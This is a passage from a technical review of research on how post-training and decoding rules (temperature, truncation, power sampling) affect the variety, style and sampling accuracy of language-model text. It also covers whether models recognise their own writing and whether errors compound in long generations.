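The experiments don't establish that this trade-off is necessary. We would expect any training that moves a well-fitted model towards a different target to raise its log loss on human text, whether or not it helps the model plan. Recurring passages are also weak evidence of an outline, since a model that gives one token very high probability at each step will repeat itself even if it never plans further ahead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few models and only one kind of post-training.

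A model might also do both jobs by predicting narrowly in one context and broadly in another. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy, or spread, of next-token predictions from a post-trained Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters. The median was about 0.03 bits on the model's own chat replies and 2.5 bits on ordinary web text, so the model had evidently not become certain about everything. Entropy doesn't measure accuracy, though, so the model's predictions of web text may still be worse than the base model's.

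### The style of assistant text

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can continue a text in its own style. They took 12,000 human texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and speech, and cut two consecutive pieces of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first piece and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each model's text with the second human piece on 66 features of grammar and rhetoric.

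GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant model, used present participial clauses ("she crossed the room, smiling at the guests") at 5.3 times the human rate and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times. It used the passive voice without a named agent about half as often as people did. It overused some words far more, including "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 percent of its texts.

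The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates than the instruction-tuned versions did. Linear classifiers using the 66 features distinguished base-model text from human text with about 75 percent accuracy, but typically reached well over 90 percent for the post-trained models. The models with 70 billion parameters had much the same stylistic tendencies as those with 8 billion. Each instruction-tuned Llama model was trained from the base model it was compared with, so post-training probably caused most of the difference. The comparison doesn't show how much of that effect came from the example responses and how much from people's ratings. The same comparison isn't possible for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released a base version.

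The prompt here asked for the style of the human text, so the models' dense, noun-heavy writing also failed to follow the request, though some users may want that style in an explanation. More recent work suggests that the problem extends to editing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had 50 percent fewer pronouns and 33 percent more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when making minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5 percent.

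Models also keep these habits when they imitate a particular person. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six models wrote reviews in the styles of individual reviewers, and each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster on a plot of all the texts. Such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the clusters are only suggestive evidence and don't show how large the differences are.

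Models also reuse stock phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that people used a larger vocabulary and more varied phrases than models. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its model-generated texts and 870 times in its large human collection. These are raw counts, so they are comparable only if the collections are of similar size.

Average rates can also hide a lack of variety. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* points out that human texts vary, so model text that varies much less is a poor imitation even if its averages match. The benchmark therefore divides the difference between human and model text by the normal variation between consecutive pieces of human text.

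### Similar answers to open questions

The loss of variety is easiest to see when a question has many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and collected 50 responses to each from every model tested. As in MAUVE, they converted each response into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. They then calculated the similarity of each pair. A score of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

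In 79 percent of cases, responses from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same one. Min-p, a decoding rule meant to increase variety, reduced only the most extreme repetition, and 61 percent of pairs still scored above 0.8.

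These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues report that responses to different requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same responses in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32 percent of such pairs scoring above 0.8. The 61 percent figure is therefore two to three times what we would expect from different ideas, so the effect is real but much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

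The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In the original plot, the answers form two regions, a larger one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, followed by a long list of less common comparisons. In the older responses that Jiang and colleagues shared, rivers appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent. The answers were therefore highly concentrated on a single idea, even though the plot shows two regions.

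Nobody knows whether people would be less repetitive than language models. They might also compare time to a river, which is one of the oldest human metaphors for it. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that such models had written most of the submissions.

The similarity scores don't compare assistants with their base models, so they also can't show whether post-training is responsible. Asvin G. and Lindsey made that comparison by sampling 50 completions at temperature 1 for each of eight open-ended requests, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. For every request, the post-trained model produced its most common topic more often than the base model produced its own, and it covered fewer topics overall.

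### Do people's ratings favour typical text?

The reward formula says that equally good answers should keep their original ratios, so it doesn't by itself explain why a model would settle on one of many equally good jokes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the people who rate responses prefer familiar text. If so, the reward has two parts, the answer's true quality and a bonus of α times the logarithm of its original probability. Putting this into the formula gives, before rescaling:

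new probability = (original probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Among equally good answers, only the power changes the relative probabilities. Suppose three equally good jokes have original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If α is four times β, the power is 5, and the first joke's probability rises to 0.97. The effect is like lowering the temperature, except that it applies to whole answers rather than to each token.

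To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from a public set of ratings, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. People tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. This supports the idea, but equally correct responses can still differ in quality. The more typical ones may be clearer, in which case the raters were rewarding a real advantage.

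Preference for typical text also can't explain the whole loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at successive stages of training for Tulu 3, a family of openly released models. The base model scored 45.4 out of 100. The score fell to 20.8 after instruction tuning and 10.8 after preference training, so the larger fall came before the model had trained on any preferences. Ratings could have contributed to that fall only indirectly, for instance if some of the example responses came from other models that had already had preference training.

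With verbalized sampling, the remedy they propose, the user asks for several responses and their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. After preference training, the Tulu model kept about two-thirds of its base model's diversity with this prompt and about a quarter with a direct request. When asked to name US states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave a distribution close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. So at least some information about the broader distribution survives post-training, which counts against a strict reading of the trade-off Li and colleagues proposed.

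Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for several answers at once, since the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, direct requests scored 1.83, requests for a list scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. The gap was larger for poems, where verbalized sampling scored 2.39 and requests for a list scored 2.07. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared asking for all the answers to a simple question with asking for all the answers and their probabilities. With up to 50 answers, adding probabilities raised the share of correct answers covered from 88.6 to 89.8 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but lowered it from 89.8 to 84.3 percent for GPT-4o.

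Other changes to the prompt can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five new ways, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

### Whether models recognise their own text

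If each model has its own style, it might be able to recognise its own writing, but it can also give that writing a high probability without recognising it. When a model generates text by plain sampling, no other model can give that text a higher average log probability, because the difference between the two averages is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. This is true even of the coin model described earlier, which has no way to identify who tossed the coin.

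*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the main early findings on whether models can recognise their own text. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models had some ability to tell their own outputs from those of people and other models, and that fine-tuning made them very good at it. Models that recognised their own text better also preferred it more strongly. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent recognition, since the models picked whichever answer seemed best. Laine and colleagues had mixed results, with some models clearly above chance.

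Later results are just as divided. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and Panickssery in which the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text on several tasks, while the base version did poorly. The researchers also found a direction in the model's hidden states that they could use to make it claim or deny authorship of a text. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models and found that most scored below a 90 percent baseline when asked whether a text was their own. Always answering "no" scores 90 percent if one text in ten is the model's own. The models were also close to chance when asked which of the ten had written a text.

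Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a less direct sign that models recognize their own text. Five post-trained models each read their own and the others' answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model's next-token predictions had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached roughly 0.15 to 0.6 bits per token at about 70 billion. A base model showed no such difference.

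They describe this as implicit recognition, but part of it has a simpler explanation. They found that models track how surprising each incoming token is and predict more confidently after unsurprising ones. A model's own text is usually unsurprising to it, so its confidence could rise even if nothing in the network represents who wrote the text.

Explicit judgements of authorship seem to work differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey sometimes wrote the opening words of a reply from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, then asked the model whether someone had done so. It often answered correctly. They could reverse its answer by replacing its stored representation of the user's question with one from a different question. The part of this change that carried information about surprise and entropy had no effect on the answer, while the rest was enough to reverse it. This may explain why Wataoka and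 colleagues traced models' preference for their own text largely to its high probability, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that probability poorly predicted whether a model would claim a text as its own.

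## How samples come to misrepresent the intended distribution

Suppose someone asks a language model to flip a fair coin in a thousand separate conversations and gets about 690 heads. This is sampling bias, because the outputs differ systematically from the distribution the person wanted.

The learned probabilities may be wrong for the task. If a model simulating fair coin tosses gives heads a probability of 0.6, plain sampling will produce about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses. The decoding rule may then change those probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 squares 0.6 and 0.4 and rescales the results, which raises the probability of heads to 0.69 and adds about 90 heads. The prompt may also leave the intended distribution unclear. "Heads or tails?" could be a request for a fair toss or a question about which side people usually name. If it is the latter, a 60 percent rate of heads might match what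 people say.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. They can first read the model's next-token probabilities before any decoding rule is applied. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) does this for coins and dice, rescaling the probabilities of the allowed outcomes to sum to one and comparing them with the true distribution. If the probabilities are already wrong, the decoding rule isn't the only cause. If they are right but the samples are not, the decoding rule is the cause. To test the prompt, researchers can reword the request or add examples and see whether the probabilities move towards the target distribution.

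Some companies reveal few or none of their models' probabilities. When a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning may determine the answer long before the token that states it. In either case, researchers have to draw many answers at temperature 1 without truncation and count how often each one appears.

### What temperature and truncation remove

Lowering the temperature makes improbable tokens rarer, while truncation rules such as top-k and top-p remove them. At a temperature of 0.5, a token that was 500 times less probable than the most probable token becomes 250,000 times less probable.

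This usually improves the text because the model picks fewer tokens that make no sense in context. A single such token can spoil what follows, since the model continues from whatever it has written.

Truncation rules also reduce variety, because they remove unusual but sensible tokens along with senseless ones. If a model's probabilities were perfect and a rule removed 5 percent of the probability at each position, the chance that a human passage of 100 tokens contained none of the removed tokens would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. Sampling with this rule could therefore produce fewer than 1 percent of the 100-token passages that people write.

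Dubois and colleagues measured how decoding affects the variety of machine text and how well software can detect it. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model, write counterparts to 2,000 human texts in English from 11 domains under 37 decoding settings. One measure of variety is the average number of words a text runs before repeated words make up too large a share of it, so a higher number means a more varied vocabulary.

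The last column of the table gives the AUROC of Binoculars, a detector that looks for text that is less surprising than human writing. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random human text as more human than a random machine text, so it is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The repetition penalty in the last row lowers the probability of tokens already in the text.

| Text | Vocabulary variety | Perplexity | AUROC |
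|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95 | 14 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28 | 2.6 | 0.993 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70 | 11 | 0.945 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 685 | 612 | 0.020 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 51 | 5.0 | 0.992 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 103 | 74 | 0.636 |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 29 | 2.7 | 0.996 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 70 | 10 | 0.973 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428 | 108 | 0.071 |

Low temperatures and strict truncation produced predictable text with a small vocabulary, which Binoculars detected almost perfectly. Temperatures above 1 produced nonsense and even changes of language. Plain sampling was slightly more varied (121) than human text, and top-p with p = 0.95 was slightly less varied (84). Text with roughly human variety was generally harder to detect, though the AUROC was still 0.92 for top-k with k = 100.

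An AUROC of 0.02 means that Binoculars scored nearly all the machine texts as more human than the human texts. Dubois and colleagues describe such near-zero results as a severe loss of accuracy, but the two groups were still well separated, and the researchers note that a second threshold, for suspiciously high scores, would fix the problem. Fast-DetectGPT, a similar detector, failed more completely. With a repetition penalty of 1.05, its AUROC was 0.44, so it could barely tell the two groups apart.

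Detectors that learn from examples also depend on the decoding rule. A classifier trained on text from temperatures above 1 was right only 52 percent of the time on text from temperatures below 1. Training on a mixture of settings raised accuracy to at least 95 percent on every one. But accuracy fell to 72 percent on average in tests with human news articles from a new source, so the classifier had partly learned the quirks of one collection of human texts.

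### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

Lowering the temperature sharpens a distribution, making probable choices even more probable. Because it sharpens each token's distribution separately, the result differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts.

Suppose a text can begin with either A (probability 0.6) or B (probability 0.4). A leads to three equally probable endings, so each text that begins with A has a probability of 0.2. B leads to only one ending, so the text that begins with B has a probability of 0.4.

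| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Squaring each token's probability | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Squaring each whole text's probability | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Squaring token by token turns A's probability of 0.6 into 0.36 and B's 0.4 into 0.16, so A's share is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts turns 0.2 into 0.04 for each of A's three texts, or 0.12 together, and gives B's one text 0.16. B's share is then 0.16/0.28, or 0.57. B now has the larger share because the most probable single text begins with it.

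*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that low-temperature sampling differs from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. To weight a token, low-temperature sampling sums the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it and then raises the sum to a power, whereas whole-text sharpening raises each text's probability to that power before summing.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show how to convert low-temperature sampling into whole-text sharpening. Each token's sharpened probability is multiplied by a factor, the sum of the sharpened probabilities of all its possible continuations. In the example, A's factor is 3 × (1/3)², or 1/3, and B's is 1. This reduces A's 0.36 to 0.12 and leaves B's 0.16 unchanged, which matches the whole-text result. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes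 the effect in terms of entropy. Compared with low temperature, whole-text sharpening favours tokens whose continuations are more predictable.

Plain sampling needs no correction for later tokens, because the learned next-token probabilities already account for everything that could follow. A low temperature sharpens these probabilities, and the sharpened probabilities no longer account for what follows in the same way. A model's output can therefore seem short-sighted because of the decoding rule, even if the learned probabilities are perfect.

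Ji and colleagues illustrate the risk with a model working out 2 + 2. The model first chooses either to guess, with probability 0.6, or to plan, with probability 0.4. Guessing gives the right answer 55 percent of the time and planning 95 percent. Low-temperature sampling, which here raises each token's probability to the fourth power, reduces the chance of planning to about 0.17. Whole-text sharpening, which raises the probability of each complete text to the same power, increases it to about 0.55. Calculated from their numbers, the overall chance of a right answer is 71 percent with plain sampling, 74 percent with low temperature and 86 percent with whole-text sharpening.

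But the correction favours predictable text whether or not it is accurate. If planning had led to the wrong answer 95 percent of the time, whole-text sharpening would have favoured that answer just as strongly.

### Does whole-text sharpening improve answers?

Exact whole-text sharpening is impractical because it requires a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it by repeated rewriting:

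1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The method picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The method keeps or rejects the new version at random, with odds that depend on how probable the old and new versions are.
4. After ten rewrites, the model starts the next block.

This method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Ji and colleagues instead estimate the correction directly by having the model write eight trial continuations for each of the eight leading candidates. Their method is up to about ten times faster.

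The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, solved with each method. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA contains difficult science questions. Both whole-text methods raised probabilities to the fourth power, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25. The last row shows results for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

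| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Karan and Du | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Ji and colleagues | 70.8 | 75.6 | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

Without further training, the whole-text methods came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and did better on programming. But low temperature alone accounts for 13 of the 21 points gained on MATH500. Later methods mainly save time. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial texts in parallel and is 7 to 40 times faster than Karan and Du's method, with similar accuracy. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain and reports speedups of up to 12.6 times.

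These methods may not work for the reason their designers gave. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that with realistic amounts of computation, their samples don't follow the sharpened distribution. When Power-SMC ran with 64 parallel texts, the texts left at the end had only six distinct beginnings. A cruder method, which kept the most probable partial texts every 64 tokens and copied them, solved 70.0 percent of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6 percent for Power-SMC. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from selecting probable texts.

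Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened distribution much more closely. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B ended up producing answers that were far too short. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than one, so whole-text sharpening tends to favour short texts. The instruction-tuned version improved, scoring 78.4 percent on MATH500 compared with 75.4 percent at low temperature.

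The benefit is also less clear on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026) tested Karan and Du's method on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. On the 2024 problems, a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters solved 9.6 percent with this method, 10.0 percent with standard sampling and 16.7 percent with greedy decoding. The greedy result reflects only five correct answers in a single run on 30 problems. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 23.1 percent.

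Sharpening can also reduce the accuracy of majority voting, a common method that generates several solutions and takes the most frequent answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that whole-text sharpening lowered the vote's accuracy in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 percentage points. This can happen in the A and B example if A's three texts reach the right answer by different routes and B's text gives a wrong one. The right answer then has a probability of 0.6 under plain sampling but 0.43 after sharpening.

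### Drawing one random number at a time

Tests with coins, dice and random numbers are useful because researchers know exactly what the distribution should be. Yan and colleagues use a similar test, with numbers from a bell curve, in their argument about planning. The results depend on whether researchers ask for one number in each of many separate conversations, so that no draw affects another, or for a list in one conversation, where the model has its earlier numbers in context.

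*Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Renda, Hopkins and Carbin, 2023) asked Llama models for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. For single draws, the study read the probability of every possible answer directly, so the decoding rule had no effect. Larger models came closer to an even spread, while an instruction-tuned version of the smallest model did worse than its base model. Adding example numbers to the prompt generally reduced the error, which suggests that part of the problem was an unclear prompt. The examples helped even when they came from a different distribution, so the models weren't simply copying their frequencies.

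Renda and colleagues found that lists were worse than single draws. But they generated the lists at a temperature of 0.8 with truncation and a repetition penalty, so the comparison mixes the effect of writing a list with the effect of the decoding rule.

More recent models show the opposite pattern. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, by requesting 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions at temperature 1 without truncation. When the models wrote the draws in lists, the median model passed a statistical test on one of the 15 distributions. When each draw came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models passed on none.

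That test is strict. With 1,000 tosses of a coin that should land heads 70 percent of the time, a model fails if its share of heads is off by more than about four percentage points, so a low pass rate doesn't show how large the errors are. Post-training probably explains much of the disagreement with the earlier study. Renda and colleagues tested mostly base models. An assistant's answers vary much less when sampled one at a time, but when it writes a list of answers, it can compensate for those it has already written.

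Other tests show that errors in single draws can be very large. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate requests for each probability. When the requested probability of "1" was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" only 2 percent of the time. All eight models tested almost always gave the answer with the higher requested probability, even when the difference was tiny. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest setting, had almost no effect.

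These prompts stated the probabilities explicitly, so an unclear request is not a good explanation.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) traced the problem to the token probabilities themselves. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of 200 requests. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 percent of requests. For some targets, the top token was more than a million times as probable as the next one. Reducing such a gap to a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2.

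They measured the errors by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Across five simple targets, the average distance was 0.19 to 0.20 for three base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a model from each stage of training, it rose at every stage of post-training:

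| OLMo-2 model | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.32 |
| After preference training | 0.41 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.44 |

Extra training alone doesn't seem to be the cause. A Qwen2.5 model with much more training on code and other ordinary text had a distance of 0.17, slightly below its base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version had 0.54. The base models weren't reliable either. All three failed on the targets that gave five outcomes unequal probabilities.

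### Stating a distribution and sampling from it

Models can often state a distribution correctly without being able to sample from it. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes this for coins and dice, and Jang and colleagues measured the gap. When they asked GPT-4o for single draws from five simple targets, the distance from the target was 0.52, compared with 0.03 when they asked it to write out the probabilities. Verbalized Sampling also recovers variety by asking for probabilities.

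The gap is less surprising when the prompt already contains the right probabilities, because the model can copy them. Jang and colleagues therefore also used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, for which the prompt didn't include the distribution of answers. When they asked the model to answer as 100 different people, described by traits such as age, education and political party, the combined answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real results. When they asked it directly for the distribution, the distance fell to 0.22. The model evidently had more information about the distribution than its simulated answers reflected.

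Reasoning doesn't make models sample at the right rate, even when they calculate that rate correctly. Yang and Zhang gave five models a genetics problem in which a fragment of genetic code matched two genes equally well. The best policy was to assign it to gene A 40 percent of the time. All five models calculated this probability but almost never chose A. After calculating the probability, a model still has to choose a final answer, and no step in its reasoning supplies a random number.

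### Lists that are too regular

In a list, a model can get the overall frequencies right and still not produce random numbers. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, asked GPT-3.5 for 10,000 sequences of random digits and compared them with an earlier study of 37 people. Each digit made up between 9.9 and 10.3 percent of the model's output, very close to the ideal 10 percent. The order was much less random:

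| Pairs of neighbouring digits | Chance | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit twice | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| Next digit up, such as 3 then 4 | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| Next digit down, such as 4 then 3 | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

A random sequence of 300 digits would have about 30 immediate repeats. People would produce about 23, and GPT-3.5 would usually produce none. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) summarises a century of research showing that people switch between outcomes too often and avoid long runs. A base model that learned from human attempts at randomness should therefore reproduce some of this bias. GPT-3.5 avoided repeats far more than people did and didn't share their preference for counting up and down, so imitation only partly explains its errors.

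Yang and Zhang found the same regularity with coins. When they asked models for ten answers that should each be "1" with a probability of 0.15, most models usually gave exactly one "1". With independent draws, this would happen only about 35 percent of the time. The models seem to treat the probability as a quota. Picking one answer at random from such a list gives roughly the right odds, but several answers from the same list are not independent.

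Models from late 2026 still have these problems. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models made ten decisions in a row and could see their earlier choices. When the two options had equal odds, five of the models chose each about half the time, but they switched on 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, compared with 50 percent for a fair coin. When the odds were unequal, the most advanced models chose the more probable option nearly every time.

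Giving these models a tool that draws random numbers almost eliminated the bias. With the tool and unequal odds, the three most advanced models chose the less probable option 179, 178 and 168 times in 960 decisions, compared with an expected 166. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning also made models sample more accurately, even from families of distributions that were not in their training examples. Generating text token by token therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning to sample well.

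## What happens when a model continues its own text

A language model trains only on human-written contexts, but when it generates text, its context increasingly consists of its own writing. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias and worry that an error too small to matter in one prediction could lead to larger errors as the text grows. Most researchers have looked for harm from self-generated context, but it may also have benefits. Yan and colleagues argue that it restores planning.

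### Why errors might compound

The usual argument has five steps:

1. A trained model still makes some errors.
2. When it generates text, each error becomes part of the context for every later token.
3. Human text seldom contains errors like these, so the model has had little practice at continuing from them.
4. The model therefore predicts less accurately after an error, which makes another error more likely.
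5. The model doesn't recover, so its text gets steadily worse.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is only partly true, because the web is full of typos, contradictions and bad arguments. The fourth and fifth are claims about how models behave, and only experiments can test them.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that exposure bias is a failure to generalise and not a flaw in the training method. If a model matched human text perfectly, the contexts it generates would be just like the human ones it trained on, and the mismatch would disappear. But as Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, every real model has some error left, and teacher forcing doesn't limit how that error spreads during generation. Log loss scores each token after human text, so a model could have an excellent log loss and still behave badly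 after its own mistakes.

A simpler version of the argument applies to tasks with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. With p = 0.99, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 37 percent. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

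*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Half the time, a model can complete ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Raising p by less than one percentage point therefore makes the achievable task ten times as long.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, so it doesn't involve exposure bias. Models will do worse than p^t if mistakes make further mistakes more likely, and better if they can notice and correct their mistakes.

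### Switching the context

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the argument in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it four kinds of context to continue: human text, text the model had written, human text with its words shuffled, and words picked at random. If errors compound, the model should write much better after human text than after its own, and the gap should widen as the context gets longer.

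The gap was small and didn't widen. On automatic measures of quality and variety, switching from the model's own text to human text improved the next 20 tokens by about 1 percent or less, for contexts of 20 to 60 tokens. He and colleagues also asked people to rate the continuations from 0 to 5 for quality and for how well they fitted the context:

| Context length | Quality after human text | Quality after model's text | Fit with human text | Fit with model's text |
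|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 tokens | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 tokens | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The gap in fit is larger, about 3 percent, but it is a partly unfair measure of the model, because even a good continuation can't fit well with a confused context.

Shuffling the words did more damage, lowering one automatic score by about 6 percent for 20-token contexts and 10 percent for 60-token contexts. But the damage shrank when the researchers let the model write for a while after a shuffled context before scoring its output. They call this self-recovery, and it contradicts the fifth step of the argument.

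In another version of the experiment, one trained model served as the language, so the true probabilities were known, and a smaller model was trained on its output. The smaller model's next-token error was only 1 to 3 percent larger after its own text than after genuine text, but nearly 90 percent larger after shuffled text.

He and colleagues suggest a reason to expect this. A model mostly produces contexts that are common in its training data, and those are the ones it has been trained on most. Exposure bias would be severe if the model were instead least accurate in the contexts it produces most often.

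These tests are better at detecting fast accumulation than slow drift. Suppose one token in 5,000 permanently derails the text. Only about 1 percent of 60-token contexts would contain a derailment, which is roughly the size of the gap that He and colleagues found, compared with about 18 percent of 1,000-token texts. He and colleagues also admit that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass their test.

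Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They treated text generation as imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, and found that errors accumulate and make the text worse, and that perplexity does not capture this.

### Entropy that rises with length

Another way to detect slow drift is to track a model's uncertainty at each position in a long text. If its own text were just like human text, its average entropy at the 900th token it writes would equal its average log loss at the 900th token of human text. Entropy calibration requires these two quantities to match, at least on average over the whole text.

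Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested four models in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* and found that each had higher perplexity on its own long generations than on human text. GPT-2's perplexity rose from 23.7 on human text to 61.2 on its own generations. The smallest rise among the four was from 28.1 to 34.7.

They also proved a limit on how large the gap can get. As Cao and colleagues restate it, if a model's KL divergence from human text is ε per token, its entropy at step t can differ from its log loss by up to

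ε + √(εt)

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality: the average of any bounded quantity can differ between two distributions by at most a constant times the square root of their KL divergence. Over t tokens, the total KL divergence is about εt.

With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.11 at the first token, 1.01 at the 100th and 3.01 at the 900th. Only the growth is meaningful, because the formula omits other factors in the original bound, including the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

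The bound gives only the worst case. Braverman and colleagues show that this case is possible, using a model that writes perfectly except for a small chance, at each token, of switching permanently to random words. Suppose that chance is 1 in 1,000, the vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, and normal text has an entropy of 3 bits per token. The flaw adds at most about 0.0014 bits per token to the log loss, which a developer would hardly notice. But by the 1,000th token, 63 percent of the model's texts have turned into random words, and the average entropy is about 9.5 bits.

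### Larger models

Cao and colleagues tested whether newer and larger models still have this problem. They used base models from four families: Pythia (410 million to 12 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion), Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). Each model continued three kinds of text from 128 tokens of human writing:

- Wikipedia articles
- stories that people wrote in response to a prompt on Reddit
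- solutions to programming contest problems.

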